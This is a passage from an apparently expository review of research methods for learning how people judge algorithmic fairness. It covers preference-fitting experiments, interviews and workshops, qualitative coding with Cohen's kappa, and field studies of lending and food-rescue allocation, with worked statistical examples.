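A follow-up study reversed the result. In *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings* (2025), Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues removed the grades and showed 224 people rankings as columns of yellow and purple bars. Each person chose the fairer of two rankings 194 times, for a total of about 43,000 choices. The paper reports 170,000 because it counts every participant in all four versions of the study, although each saw only one. With 100 candidates, people could reliably detect differences of 0.05 to 0.15 in ARP, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 in NDKL. The researchers conclude that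 ARP is closer to people's perceptions. However, participants had first completed 12 practice rounds with feedback on which answers were correct according to the metric they were about to judge. The study therefore shows which metric people can learn to see in a pattern of colours, but provides little evidence about which one they would endorse.

### Rules that participants might reject

The main objection to inferring rules is that the rule on a short list that best fits a participant's choices may be one the participant would reject if someone explained it. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, argue that indirect methods save participants mental effort but don't show them the metrics, so their choices may not reflect what they think.

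The arithmetic of adaptive testing makes this a serious risk. Suppose a participant in the bank's experiment dislikes any model that refuses several people in a row, a rule that isn't on the list. Over 20 tests, her answers happen to fit demographic parity 12 times and equal opportunity 8 times. The formula gives demographic parity a probability of 0.9998, but only because the other candidate fits worse. Demographic parity matches just 60% of her answers, whereas it should match about 90% of a real follower's.

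A simple safeguard is to include coin tossing among the candidates. The probability of any particular set of 20 answers is 0.5²⁰ for coin tossing, and this participant's answers have a probability of 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸ under demographic parity with 10% errors. The answers are about 340 times more probable under coin tossing, so the program would report that it had found no rule. Srivastava and colleagues checked with a simulation that random answers would not usually lead to demographic parity. But they acknowledge assuming that at least one of their metrics represents human judgment well.

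Their own data give the objection some support. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 20 people per scenario, menus showed how unequal each algorithm was on every metric. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of the 20 people who judged crime software. It fitted only nine of the 20 who judged cancer software, compared with 73% in the main experiment. The paper reports a majority in both scenarios, but nine out of 20 is not a majority. The sample is too small to say how large the drop was, but seeing the figures may have changed some people's choices.

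The reply is that direct questions require more understanding, and people can misunderstand an explanation too. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) cites research on dividing goods in which people favoured stricter definitions of fairness over relaxed ones but often struggled to tell them apart. Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, turn the principles behind common metrics into statements that people can accept or reject. The statements are much easier to read than formulas, but people can favour metrics that conflict with one another. A participant who agrees with two incompatible statements hasn't told a developer which one to give up, as they would by choosing between two models.

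The two approaches can correct each other. After fitting a rule, the researcher can describe it to the participant in plain words, show her a case where it has an unwelcome result, and ask whether she accepts the rule. For demographic parity, the bank in that case could refuse an applicant who would repay in one group and lend to one who would default in the other. If she rejects the rule, the researcher should not report it as her view, however well it fits her choices. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities first, then using those to interpret their choices. Explaining the metrics takes more time and usually requires an interview or workshop.

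### Testing a fitted rule on held-out choices

A rule should also predict choices that the researcher did not use to find it. Ali and colleagues tested this by showing each participant another 15 random comparisons after the search had ended, without telling them that anything had changed. The fitted metrics predicted between 11 and 15 of each participant's 15 choices, or about 91% on average.

The researchers point out that those numbers should be compared with a baseline. Two randomly chosen classifiers may differ so much that anyone who fears missed cancers would choose the same one, and a metric fitted to a different participant would then predict that choice almost as well. A researcher can check this by using each participant's metric to predict another participant's choices. If the predictions hardly get worse, the metrics reflect what the participants have in common rather than what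 each of them thinks.

Fifteen choices are also too few to judge a single person's rule. Someone tossing a coin would have about a 6% chance of matching the fitted metric on at least 11 of the 15, so the participant with the lowest score might not have been following it at all. Pooling participants gives a more precise average, and more held-out choices per person would help identify the people whom the method fits badly. Even a perfect rule won't predict every answer, because people change some of their choices when asked again.

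The held-out questions should include cases on which the leading rules disagree. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, a 2025 study of public spending, shows how to construct them. Suppose a participant's ideal budget gives three services 40%, 30% and 30%, and she has to choose between these alternatives:

| Budget | Total distance from her ideal | Smallest share of its ideal that any service gets |
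|---|---|---|
| 55, 35, 10 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 20, 15, 65 | 70 | 0.50 |

Someone who wants to stay close to the ideal overall will choose the top row, while someone who cares most about the worst-funded service will choose the bottom row. A bank can offer people a similar choice between lending models. It should also vary conditions that were held constant during fitting, for example by including models with different overall accuracy, because developers will have to weigh accuracy against fairness when they choose a model to use.

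## Letting people define fairness in interviews and workshops

In interviews, workshops and open survey questions, participants can raise concerns that researchers haven't listed. The German credit dataset, for example, records whether each applicant has a registered telephone, but researchers who use it to study fairness usually check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked people without AI training which of the 20 recorded characteristics a credit model shouldn't discriminate on. Of the 26 people in the analysis, 15 chose the telephone, a concern that a questionnaire about age and gender would have missed.

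Open methods can also produce criteria, meaning tests that a system can pass or fail. For example, the concern "My phone has nothing to do with my loan" can become the criterion "The model must give the telephone no weight," which a developer can check.

### From the opening question to coded themes

A bank could interview refused applicants one at a time, or invite four to six of them to a workshop, and take these steps:

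1. Ask about an experience. "Tell me about your loan application" is neutral, while "What was unfair about it?" assumes a complaint.
2. Follow up in the participant's own words. If she says the letter was cold, ask what made it cold, not whether the software was biased.
3. Describe a specific case and ask what should count in the decision. In a workshop, have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks.
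4. Ask for the three most important factors, and who would gain or lose if the bank followed them.
5. Ask what would show that the bank had succeeded or failed.
6. Only then show metrics, error rates or other prepared material, and note which answers change.
7. Read the main points back and let participants correct them.

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence at Kiva, a nonprofit whose website recommends small loans for the public to fund. Nine employees took part in three online workshops of two one-hour sessions each. They began by telling a story about a time they had worried about fairness at work. They then discussed which loans Kiva should show to a new lender and which it should recommend by email to an existing one. For each case, they listed the relevant factors, chose three,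 and considered how these would affect lenders and borrowers.

Several of their concerns had little to do with how Kiva distributes money. One employee thought a large, clear photo of a smiling borrower would attract lenders, which seemed unfair to other borrowers. Another suggested rotating the loans on the page, as farmers' markets rotate their stalls so that everyone gets a good spot. A third asked how far Kiva should be "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserve support. Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness, but participants struggled to say how Kiva could measure whether people felt fairly treated.

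No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries raised practical and ethical problems. Borrowers might have chosen different indicators from the participants. One of the participants' most popular indicators was how many lenders come back to lend again. One employee argued that returning lenders put in more money, so Kiva can serve more borrowers.

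After the sessions, researchers transcribe the recordings and code them. A code is a short label for an idea, and a theme is a group of related codes. One researcher reads everything, drafts codes, and writes a definition for each, with examples of what belongs and what doesn't. The bank's codebook might contain this entry:

- Code: wants a conversation
- Definition: the applicant thinks she should have been able to explain her situation to a person
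- Include: "Nobody asked why I missed those payments"
- Exclude: complaints that the letter gave no reasons

The researcher then applies the finished codebook to every transcript, because the early ones predate some of the codes. It helps to apply theory late. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found their themes in the transcripts before they sorted them into distributive, procedural and interactional justice (which combines interpersonal and informational fairness). Researchers who start from those headings may overlook an answer that fits none of them.

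### Agreement between coders

Two people can read the same answer differently. To find out how often this happens, they code a sample separately and compare the results. Suppose two coders decide whether "wants a conversation" applies to each of 200 answers:

| | Second coder: applies | Second coder: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: applies | 85 | 15 |
| First coder: does not apply | 15 | 85 |

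They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But each of them uses the code for half of the answers, so they would agree on about 50% even if they assigned it at random (0.5 × 0.5 for "applies" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "does not apply"). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

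Correcting for chance matters when a code is rare. If each coder applies a code to 10 of the 200 answers, but only five of those answers are the same, they still agree on 95% of all answers because neither applies the code to the other 185. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47. Researchers should calculate kappa for each code separately. If it is low, they can discuss the disagreements, sharpen the definition and test it on new answers.

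Many qualitative researchers regard coding as interpretation and settle differences by discussion instead of calculating kappa. That is reasonable when the aim is to discover concerns, since an observation can be valuable even if only one coder made it. It is harder to defend when a study reports how many people gave each reason, because another coder might have reached different numbers.

### Why Germans found automated decisions fair or unfair

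Open questions can also be part of a large survey. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, by Daria Szafran and Ruben Bach of the University of Mannheim, analyses answers from the German Internet Panel, which recruits a random sample of the population aged 16 to 75. In July 2021, each respondent read four scenarios in random order, one each about banking, criminal justice, hiring and unemployment. The 42 versions varied in three ways:

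- whether the decision helped people or penalised them, for example by hiring them or by ending their contract after a trial period
- whether the program also used information about them from the internet
- whether the program decided alone, made a recommendation, or only processed data for a human to evaluate

Respondents received no definition of fairness. They rated each scenario on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair". After the first scenario, they also explained their answer in response to a question that repeated their rating, such as "Why do you find this way of making a decision not very fair?"

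Of the 4,090 respondents, 3,697 wrote at least five characters, and 3,404 of their answers were clear and relevant enough to code. Szafran led the coding and discussed each step with Bach. They developed 23 codes from the answers and assigned up to five to each. These were the most frequent:

| Reason | Answers | Share of coded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every person is different, so a program can't judge one by comparison with others | 745 | 22% |
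| Data can't capture a whole life | 600 | 18% |
| Only people should decide about people | 513 | 15% |
| Software is useful as long as a human stays in control | 404 | 12% |
| The people involved should talk to each other | 388 | 11% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because they are shares of all 4,366 codes assigned, not of the answers.

The most common objection is to statistical prediction itself. A bank can't resolve it by equalising approval rates or error rates across groups, because the applicant still gets a decision based on how other people behaved. The risk that a program might learn historical discrimination from its training data, which many fairness metrics address, came up in only 11 answers. Another 134 expressed a more general worry that software would shut some people out of jobs or loans.

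Of the 23 codes, 19 appeared mostly with unfavourable ratings. The four that appeared mostly with favourable ratings were human control over the software, its objectivity, its usefulness for a particular purpose, and the idea that people should get what they have earned. Respondents mentioned the need for a conversation more often when the decision was a penalty, so a bank might start by offering calls to the people it refuses.

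The random sample makes these figures better evidence about the general population than those from most interview studies, but the answers are shallow. Half had 12 words or fewer, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. The wording of the scenarios may also have influenced the ranking. For example, the hiring text said the program compares an applicant's information with that of current employees, which may have prompted people to object to comparisons. Szafran and Bach acknowledge that their coding may be subjective and report no kappa. A second coder would probably get the same ranking of the most common reasons, but the count of 11 could easily change.

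### Negotiating a choice of metrics

Workshops can also show whether people with different views can agree. For *EARN Fairness* (explain, ask, review and negotiate), Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI. Each attended a one-hour individual session and was due to attend a one-hour team session.

In the individual session, participants used software that explained eight metrics for a credit model. It described each metric in plain language, drew bar charts, and showed every applicant as an icon, so that participants could see who entered the calculation. They could also change a prediction and watch the fairness scores respond. They then ranked their three favourite metrics, gave reasons, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. Three metrics were especially popular:

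- Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who share a relevant characteristic, such as the same type of job. Seven people ranked it first.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if the applicant's record showed, for example, a different gender. Six ranked it first.
- Consistency requires similar decisions for applicants with similar records. Five ranked it first.

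These figures include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although Srivastava and colleagues had matched most of their participants to it in a different task.

The researchers then formed three teams, separating people with similar rankings so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team had to choose or define a metric that all its members could accept, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

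The first team voted to drop the least popular metrics, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first, and to use counterfactual fairness to review a case if the applicant complained. In the second team, everyone presented their favourites and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It settled on conditional statistical parity followed by both of the metrics for individuals. In the third team, which had five members because one person didn't attend, two speakers dominated the debate. The team put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

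People's preferences seem to have moved less than these agreements suggest. Discussion helped some participants understand the metrics. One member of the first team realised how hard it would be to explain which applicants count as "similar". But Luo and colleagues didn't collect individual rankings again afterwards, so it isn't clear whether anyone was persuaded or just gave way. The rules also encouraged compromise, because everyone had to agree and adding another person's metric was easier than giving up your own.

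Choosing a combination of metrics can leave the trade-off between them unresolved. Suppose that women in skilled jobs have lower savings, on average, than men in skilled jobs. A model that uses savings but not gender satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it approves these women at a lower rate than the men and so violates conditional statistical parity. The bank could equalise the rates by requiring lower savings from women, but then changing an applicant's gender would change some decisions. The teams' order of priority determines which metric to apply first, but not how much of one to sacrifice for the other.

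### Criteria that people built themselves

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) went further and asked people to create their own criteria. They recruited 18 potential decision subjects with no training or professional experience in AI, 12 of whom had previously been approved for a loan. The participants examined a model that sorts applicants in the German dataset into good and bad credit risks with 76% accuracy. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the results. Each participant worked individually with researchers for about 95 minutes.

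The researchers first showed participants examples of applicants, explained how the model worked and which characteristics it relied on, and introduced legally protected characteristics. They then asked "What does fairness mean to you", or how participants would expect to assess whether the AI was fair. After participants answered in their own words, the researchers gave them cards that explained eight existing metrics with text and pictures. Participants then turned their ideas into criteria and saw whether the model met them.

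Most participants tried to imagine how the software might treat other people unfairly, but five drew on their own disadvantages. One attributed an earlier rejection to being an immigrant. Many participants also defined the protected groups differently than usual. Studies of this dataset normally protect applicants under 25, but one participant wanted to protect those over 65 as well.

The prototype had four parts, which correspond to the four kinds of criteria that people built:

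| Kind of criterion | How participants could build it | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | Choose a metric, the groups to compare and a tolerance for unfairness | 15 | 8 |
| Combination of outcome metrics | Join metrics with "and" or "or", rank them or weight them | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | Define a probability from predictions, actual credit and applicants' characteristics | 6 | 5 |
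| Procedural rule | State which characteristics may count, and how much | 18 | 12 |

If an idea didn't fit the prototype, participants explained or sketched it. The researchers helped them structure the idea and wrote the code for the test during the session.

Even when participants used an existing metric, they often applied it to an unusual group. One required that people with good credit in unskilled jobs have the same chance of a good rating as people with good credit in other jobs. This is equal opportunity applied to occupation instead of gender or age. Only two of the 15 criteria in this category concerned a legally protected characteristic. All eight combinations used "and", so the model had to satisfy every part. Three of the new outcome metrics measured how often the model wrongly gave people with good credit a bad rating, without comparing groups.

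Procedural rules were the most common kind of criterion. One participant wanted the model to use credit history and savings, to give gender and age no weight, and to give credit history more weight than anything else. If w stands for the weight of a characteristic, the criterion is:

w(credit history) ≠ 0 and w(savings) ≠ 0 and w(gender) = 0 and w(age) = 0 and w(credit history) > w(f) for every other characteristic f

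The prototype scored such criteria by the share of rules that the model followed. A model that followed three of these five rules would score 60%, so someone who tolerated a shortfall of up to 20% would consider it unfair. Most of the tolerances participants set were between 0% and 20%.

The formula is precise, but it may not capture everything the participant wanted. A model that gives gender no weight can still disadvantage women through other characteristics, such as length of employment. The researcher should therefore show the participant the approval rates for men and women under her rule and ask whether she still considers the model fair. Weights can also be negative, so a characteristic that strongly lowers the score would count as less important than one that slightly raises it. Comparing the absolute values of the weights would fix this.

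The results that participants saw were also limited by the dataset, which contains only 1,000 applicants. Some of the groups that participants defined had no members in the test data, so the prototype filled these gaps with artificial applicants generated from patterns in the real data. This let the session continue, but a verdict that relies on artificial applicants is weak evidence of how the model treats real ones.

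The study shows that people without technical training can do this work. Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a final quiz about fairness concepts and rated the overall workload at 7 out of 21, though they found the task mentally demanding. The quiz shows that they understood the concepts, but not that the criteria expressed their own views.

### Problems with open methods

The samples are small, so they usually reveal common concerns but miss many rare ones. If 5% of a bank's applicants have a particular concern, a random group of 18 has a 60% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁸). If 10% have it, the chance is 85%. Small samples also give poor estimates of how common a concern is. Twelve of 18 people built a procedural criterion, but even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%.

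The researchers recruited participants through public postings and a university's social media channels, and 14 of the 18 had a degree. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for larger samples that include marginalised groups. *EARN Fairness* and *I think this is fair* share several authors with the 2026 study and used the same dataset, so the three studies don't independently confirm one another.

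Dominant speakers are mainly a problem in groups. The individual sessions in *EARN Fairness* were a good safeguard because everyone had recorded a view before two speakers dominated the third team's discussion, but they couldn't make the final agreement more balanced. A facilitator can also ask each person to speak in turn and collect private rankings at the end. Speaking in turn only helps the people who attend, though, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that those who are most vocal or have the most free time may be overrepresented among them.

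Individual sessions remove pressure from other participants but give the researcher more influence. In *I think this is fair*, the researcher could explain the procedure and the software but not offer opinions about fairness. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the analysis. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people and left four out of the analysis because those four judged fairness by which information the model should use to assess whether someone could afford a loan. The study was about outcomes, so the exclusion fit its aim, and the paper reports it openly. But anyone who reads only the main results will underestimate the participants' interest in procedures. In the 2026 study, which allowed procedural criteria, two-thirds of participants built one.

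The 2026 researchers played a more active role because they helped turn vague ideas into formulas. As a safeguard, they asked participants to review and confirm the result, which works only if people can tell whether a formula matches what they meant. The paper describes one criterion as applying to loans of up to a year, but the formula covers loans of up to 24 months. The slip may have happened when the researchers wrote the paper, but it shows how easily a translation can go wrong. Here too, it would be safer to show participants some of the formula's results before they confirm it.

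Metric cards may give participants the ideas they illustrate, and the style of explanation also matters. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which members of the public interpreted the same metric differently depending on how it was explained. As their main precautions, Luo and colleagues asked participants for their own ideas before showing the cards, and told them that the cards were examples that shouldn't change those ideas. They report that feedback from a pilot suggested the cards didn't influence the criteria, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

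Of the 29 outcome criteria, 23 used metrics from the cards, alone or in combination. The researchers treat the share of good applicants who are rejected as the participants' own idea, because no card showed it. But the equal opportunity card covered the share of good applicants who are approved, which is 100% minus the share rejected.

The procedural criteria are better evidence that participants were thinking for themselves. The cards covered only outcomes, and ten of the 18 procedural criteria were that engineers should leave certain characteristics out of the training data, which participants had no way to express in the prototype. But participants had heard about protected characteristics and the model's weights before the opening question, so some may have been repeating what they had just learned.

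The precautions therefore help, but they aren't sufficient. A future study could ask the opening question before explaining anything about the model or the law. It could also give the cards to a random half of the participants before they build their criteria and to the other half afterwards. If both halves built similar criteria, the cards would be a less likely source of the ideas. But with only nine people in each half, the comparison would detect only a very large effect. An easier check is to have the opening answers coded by someone who hasn't seen the final criteria, and then count how many of those criteria already appear in the answers.

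## Studying people who are subject to a working system

An applicant who has just been refused a loan has a stake in the decision and knows only what the bank has told her, unlike someone reading about a fictional refusal. Her view of whether the decision was fair may reflect her history with the bank, such as 20 years as a customer or a rude phone call. She also has time to change that view, for instance when an appeal succeeds or a neighbour with a lower income gets a loan.

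Researchers have several ways to study real decisions:

| Method | What it records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment that divides real goods | Ratings and choices when people keep the result | High stakes and dependence on an institution |
| Interview after a decision | How someone understood the decision and what it cost them | How common the experience is |
| Diary or repeated short survey | When a view changes, and after what event | People who drop out |
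| Analysis of complaints and appeals | Problems that people thought worth reporting | People who stay silent |
| Audit by ordinary users | How the system treats the people who test it | Why it treats them that way |

An interview works best if the participant brings the letter and goes through events in order, saying what she knew at each point. With her permission, the researcher can then compare her account with the bank's file. The interviewer should come from outside the bank, since an applicant who hopes to apply again might not criticise the bank to its staff.

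### Following people over time

Suppose a bank asks applicants to rate its fairness on a seven-point scale when they apply and again a week after the decision. Accepted applicants go from 4.6 to 5.5, and rejected ones from 4.4 to 3.0. A single survey after the decision would show the 2.5-point gap between the groups, but not that the gap was only 0.2 points when they applied. A third survey, three months later, would show whether these changes last. The bank still couldn't tell how much of the drop among rejected applicants came from the refusal and how much from the wording of the rejection letter.

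Diaries give more detail. Participants can write entries at fixed times or whenever something happens, such as a phone call or a request for documents. Entries at fixed times also cover the weeks when people are waiting for the bank and nothing happens. For couriers whose app assigns work every day, one or two questions at the end of each week may be enough. Keeping a diary can make people notice more unfairness than they otherwise would, so it helps to have a comparison group that answers questions only at the start and end of the study.

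The people who stop answering surveys are often the ones whose answers matter most. Suppose that 70 of 100 couriers rate an app 5 and the other 30 rate it 2, for an average of 4.1. If those 30 quit, the average rises to 5.0 even though nobody has changed their rating. Researchers should therefore compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones, and try to interview those who leave.

### Dividing real goods

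In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave people a small but real stake by having them divide food they could take home. They recruited 71 people through a university website and campus flyers, and ran 23 sessions with groups of two to seven. The items, such as crisps and chocolate bars, cost between $1 and $5. Participants assigned points to the items they wanted, and Spliddit, a public website that divides goods by mathematical rules of fairness, allocated the items.

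Participants rated the result three times on a seven-point scale. They rated it first after seeing only the result, then after seeing how the algorithm worked and what points and items everyone had, and finally after trying out other allocations individually and discussing as a group whether to change the result. The table shows how fair they found their own share. The averages for all participants after the first phase are calculated from the two groups' figures.

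| First rating | People | Bare result | After explanation | After adjustment and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (6 or 7) | 44 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Less fair (5 or lower) | 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Everyone | 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

The explanation seems to have disappointed satisfied participants and reassured dissatisfied ones, but chance could produce the same pattern. People who first give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and people who first give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one, even if nothing happens in between. The bottom row avoids this problem, and it shows almost no overall change after the explanation and a clear rise after the adjustment phase.

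The interviews suggest that the explanation did affect some people. Fifteen participants who had received their first choice had assumed that everyone got what they wanted, and they thought the result less fair once they saw that others had done worse. Outcome favourability would have led them to defend the result, so knowing how others fared can outweigh it.

Only 22% of the groups changed the allocation, so getting better items can't explain most of the final rise. Some participants tried other allocations and found that none was better, while others valued hearing why someone wanted an item. But every group went through all the phases in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of having control from that of talking to each other.

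It also found two side effects that matter for real institutions. Twelve participants blamed bad results on how people had assigned their points instead of on the algorithm. A bank's letter that lists an applicant's own data could similarly lead her to blame herself for an unfair rule. The point totals also discouraged some groups from changing the algorithm's result. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. A third person objected that the giver's total would fall, and the group left the allocation unchanged.

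### A food charity's allocation rule

Two other studies involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its staff choose a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. Under time pressure, staff often chose organisations they happened to remember or that reliably answered the phone.

In 2017, before the charity had an algorithm for this, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, reported interviews with people on every side of the service. The paper reports 31 participants, but its table lists 26: one manager, four donors, five recipient organisations, five volunteers, five food pantry clients and six members of the public. Lizarondo belonged to the charity, which gave the researchers access but also an interest in the result.

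The interviewers first asked participants what a fair distribution would be, then showed them three possible rules: give the food to the nearest organisation, draw one at random, or give needier organisations a better chance in the draw. Participants could choose one, combine them or propose their own. The manager thought a mix of efficiency and need was fairest. Stakeholders had different notions of fairness. The researchers concluded that automation should preserve the social contact that makes the work meaningful.

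*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee and ten co-authors, describes how such views became a rule. Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting one couple as a single volunteer. The process had five steps:

1. Participants chose between two possible recipients of a donation 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, the time since their last donation and other factors. A program inferred how much weight each participant gave to each factor.
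2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule.
3. They compared the two models' predictions for 50 new choices and picked the model that represented them better. Ten picked the inferred model and five their own rule.
4. For each donation, everyone's model ranked the possible recipients, and a weighted vote combined the rankings. On average, participants wanted staff to have 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.
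5. A staff member saw the top 12 organisations and made the final decision.

How the researchers asked people about their preferences influenced the answers. One staff member's written rule favoured poorer areas, but her choices between specific recipients favoured short journeys. She picked the model based on her choices because it was closer to what mattered in practice.

The researchers tested the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality on an index from 0, where every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one gets them all. Staff decisions scored 68, the combined rule 42 and random selection 32. With the combined rule, the median delivery distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and the median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The results are simulated, so they don't show whether organisations would have accepted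 the food or volunteers would have delivered it.

Participants said that including several groups made the rule fairer and increased their trust. However, only 15 of the original 23 completed all the sessions, and four of the six donors were among those who left. The people who stayed had spent hours building the rule, and one donor called it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, including poverty and access to food. The food pantries' clients had no vote because the researchers lacked their contact details and thought the clients knew too little about the service. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The study doesn't show how fair the rule would seem to the hundreds of organisations that had no part in designing it.

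The researchers planned to put the system into use and study its long-term effects, but co-author Procaccia (2026) still presented only the results on past donations in the lecture *Social Choice and AI*. The work did influence a live product. In *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the nonprofit software supplier Food Rescue Hero traces its efforts to choose recipients more fairly to a partnership with Lee. Ridge's *People Over Algorithms* describes a feature that suggests recipients based on factors such as how long ago they last received food, but leaves the decision to staff.

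Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the feature launched. That is encouraging, but the increase may be small in absolute terms, such as from two deliveries to four, and sites selected for an unusually low count would tend to recover anyway. A comparison with similar sites that didn't have the feature would help show how much of the increase is due to it.

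Other field projects have changed who gets what. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) reports that a new algorithm at Feeding America, a network of food banks, sent more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste. On the website VolunteerMatch, a redesign left fewer volunteering opportunities unfilled without reducing sign-ups. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*, VolunteerMatch has made its new algorithm the default. These changes improved distributive fairness by one reasonable standard, but finding out whether the smaller food banks feel more fairly treated would require asking them.

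### When rejected people don't reply

A survey of real applicants can go badly wrong if the outcome affects who answers. Suppose that a bank accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 600. The accepted would rate its fairness 5.5 on average, and the rejected 3. Half of the accepted reply, but only a tenth of the rejected:

- Observed mean: (200 × 5.5 + 60 × 3) / 260 ≈ 4.9
- True mean: (400 × 5.5 + 600 × 3) / 1,000 = 4.0

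The bank would report a favourable rating, above the scale's midpoint of 4, when the true average is exactly 4. Sending the survey to more people wouldn't help, because the same proportions would reply. If a reminder raised the reply rate among rejected applicants to 30%, the observed mean would drop to about 4.3. A manager might think the bank had become less fair, although nobody's opinion had changed.

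The bank knows whom it rejected, so it can report the two groups separately and weight them by their true sizes. That gives exactly 4.0 here, but only because the rejected people who replied are typical of everyone it rejected.

To check whether they are, the bank could have an independent researcher telephone a random sample of 60 of the 540 rejected applicants who didn't reply and pay them for their time. Answers from most of those 60 would be more informative than another few hundred from accepted applicants. The bank should also promise in the invitation that answers won't affect future applications, and it has to keep that promise by never seeing who said what.

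### Complaints and appeals

People who complain have a real stake in the decision, and they often describe problems that no questionnaire mentions. Researchers can code their complaints like interview answers, recording the decision, the reason for the complaint, the remedy requested and what the institution did. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of fairness, because people complain only if they notice a problem, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble.

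Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 500 people. If 20% of them suspect a mistake, half of those know how to complain, and 30% of those do so, the bank receives 15 complaints (500 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3). If it then prints the complaints address on every letter, so that everyone knows how to complain, the number doubles to 30. The extra complaints make the bank look worse, although it makes as many mistakes as before and has become easier to challenge.

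Some people can't complain effectively because nobody tells them enough to identify the mistake. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes an algorithm called RUGS that cut the hours of care disabled people received at home. Nobody could explain to one recipient why her hours had fallen. The state abandoned the algorithm only three years later, after the people affected, legal advocates and the media campaigned against it and a court invalidated it. During those years, a low number of successful appeals would have been weak evidence that the cuts were fair.

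The people who do complain may also not be typical of the rest. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but the volunteers' models in *WeBuildAI* varied widely. One staff member wondered whether the charity had mainly heard from volunteers who minded the driving.

Raman, Tang and colleagues, in *RescueLens* (2026), found that volunteers at the same charity rarely leave written comments. Feedback since 2018 included 14,439 comments from more than 200,000 trips, or about seven per 100. They built a tool that uses a language model to sort comments into seven types of problem, such as a closed pantry or wrong directions. It has processed more than 1,200 comments since May 2025. It also ranks donors by how often volunteers had trouble, so staff can focus on the 0.5% of donors responsible for over 30% of the problems.

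Raman and colleagues tested the tool on 125 comments that two people had also labelled. About 31% of the comments reported a problem. According to the paper's results table, the tool found 97.4% of these, and 83.3% of the comments it flagged did report one. The abstract gives 96% and 71%. By either set of figures, the tool misses few of the problems that people write down. It can't find problems that nobody reports, and none of its seven categories covers whether the charity distributes food fairly. The feedback also comes from volunteer drivers rather than the people who eat the food.

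An advantage of appeals is that someone re-examines the decision. But applicants with good evidence are more likely to appeal, so if a bank reverses 60% of the refusals that people appeal, the error rate among all refusals may be lower. Reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody challenged, gives a better estimate. If reviewers find mistakes in 10 out of 200, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Comparing these 10 people with those who appealed would also show who doesn't use the appeals process.

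### Audits by ordinary users

Users can test a system without access to the institution's records by comparing how it treats different people. Their choice of comparisons shows researchers which differences in treatment users suspect. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) was an early attempt to equip people outside the technology industry to do such testing.

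Suppose riders suspect a taxi app of charging more to people with expensive phones. They form 30 pairs, each with one expensive phone and one cheap one, and both riders in a pair request the same trip from the same place at the same moment. The expensive phone gets the higher fare in 21 pairs, and the cheap one does in the other nine. If the phone made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The result is a good reason to investigate, but the riders' accounts may also differ in age or past spending. Swapping phones and repeating the test would help rule out those differences as the cause.

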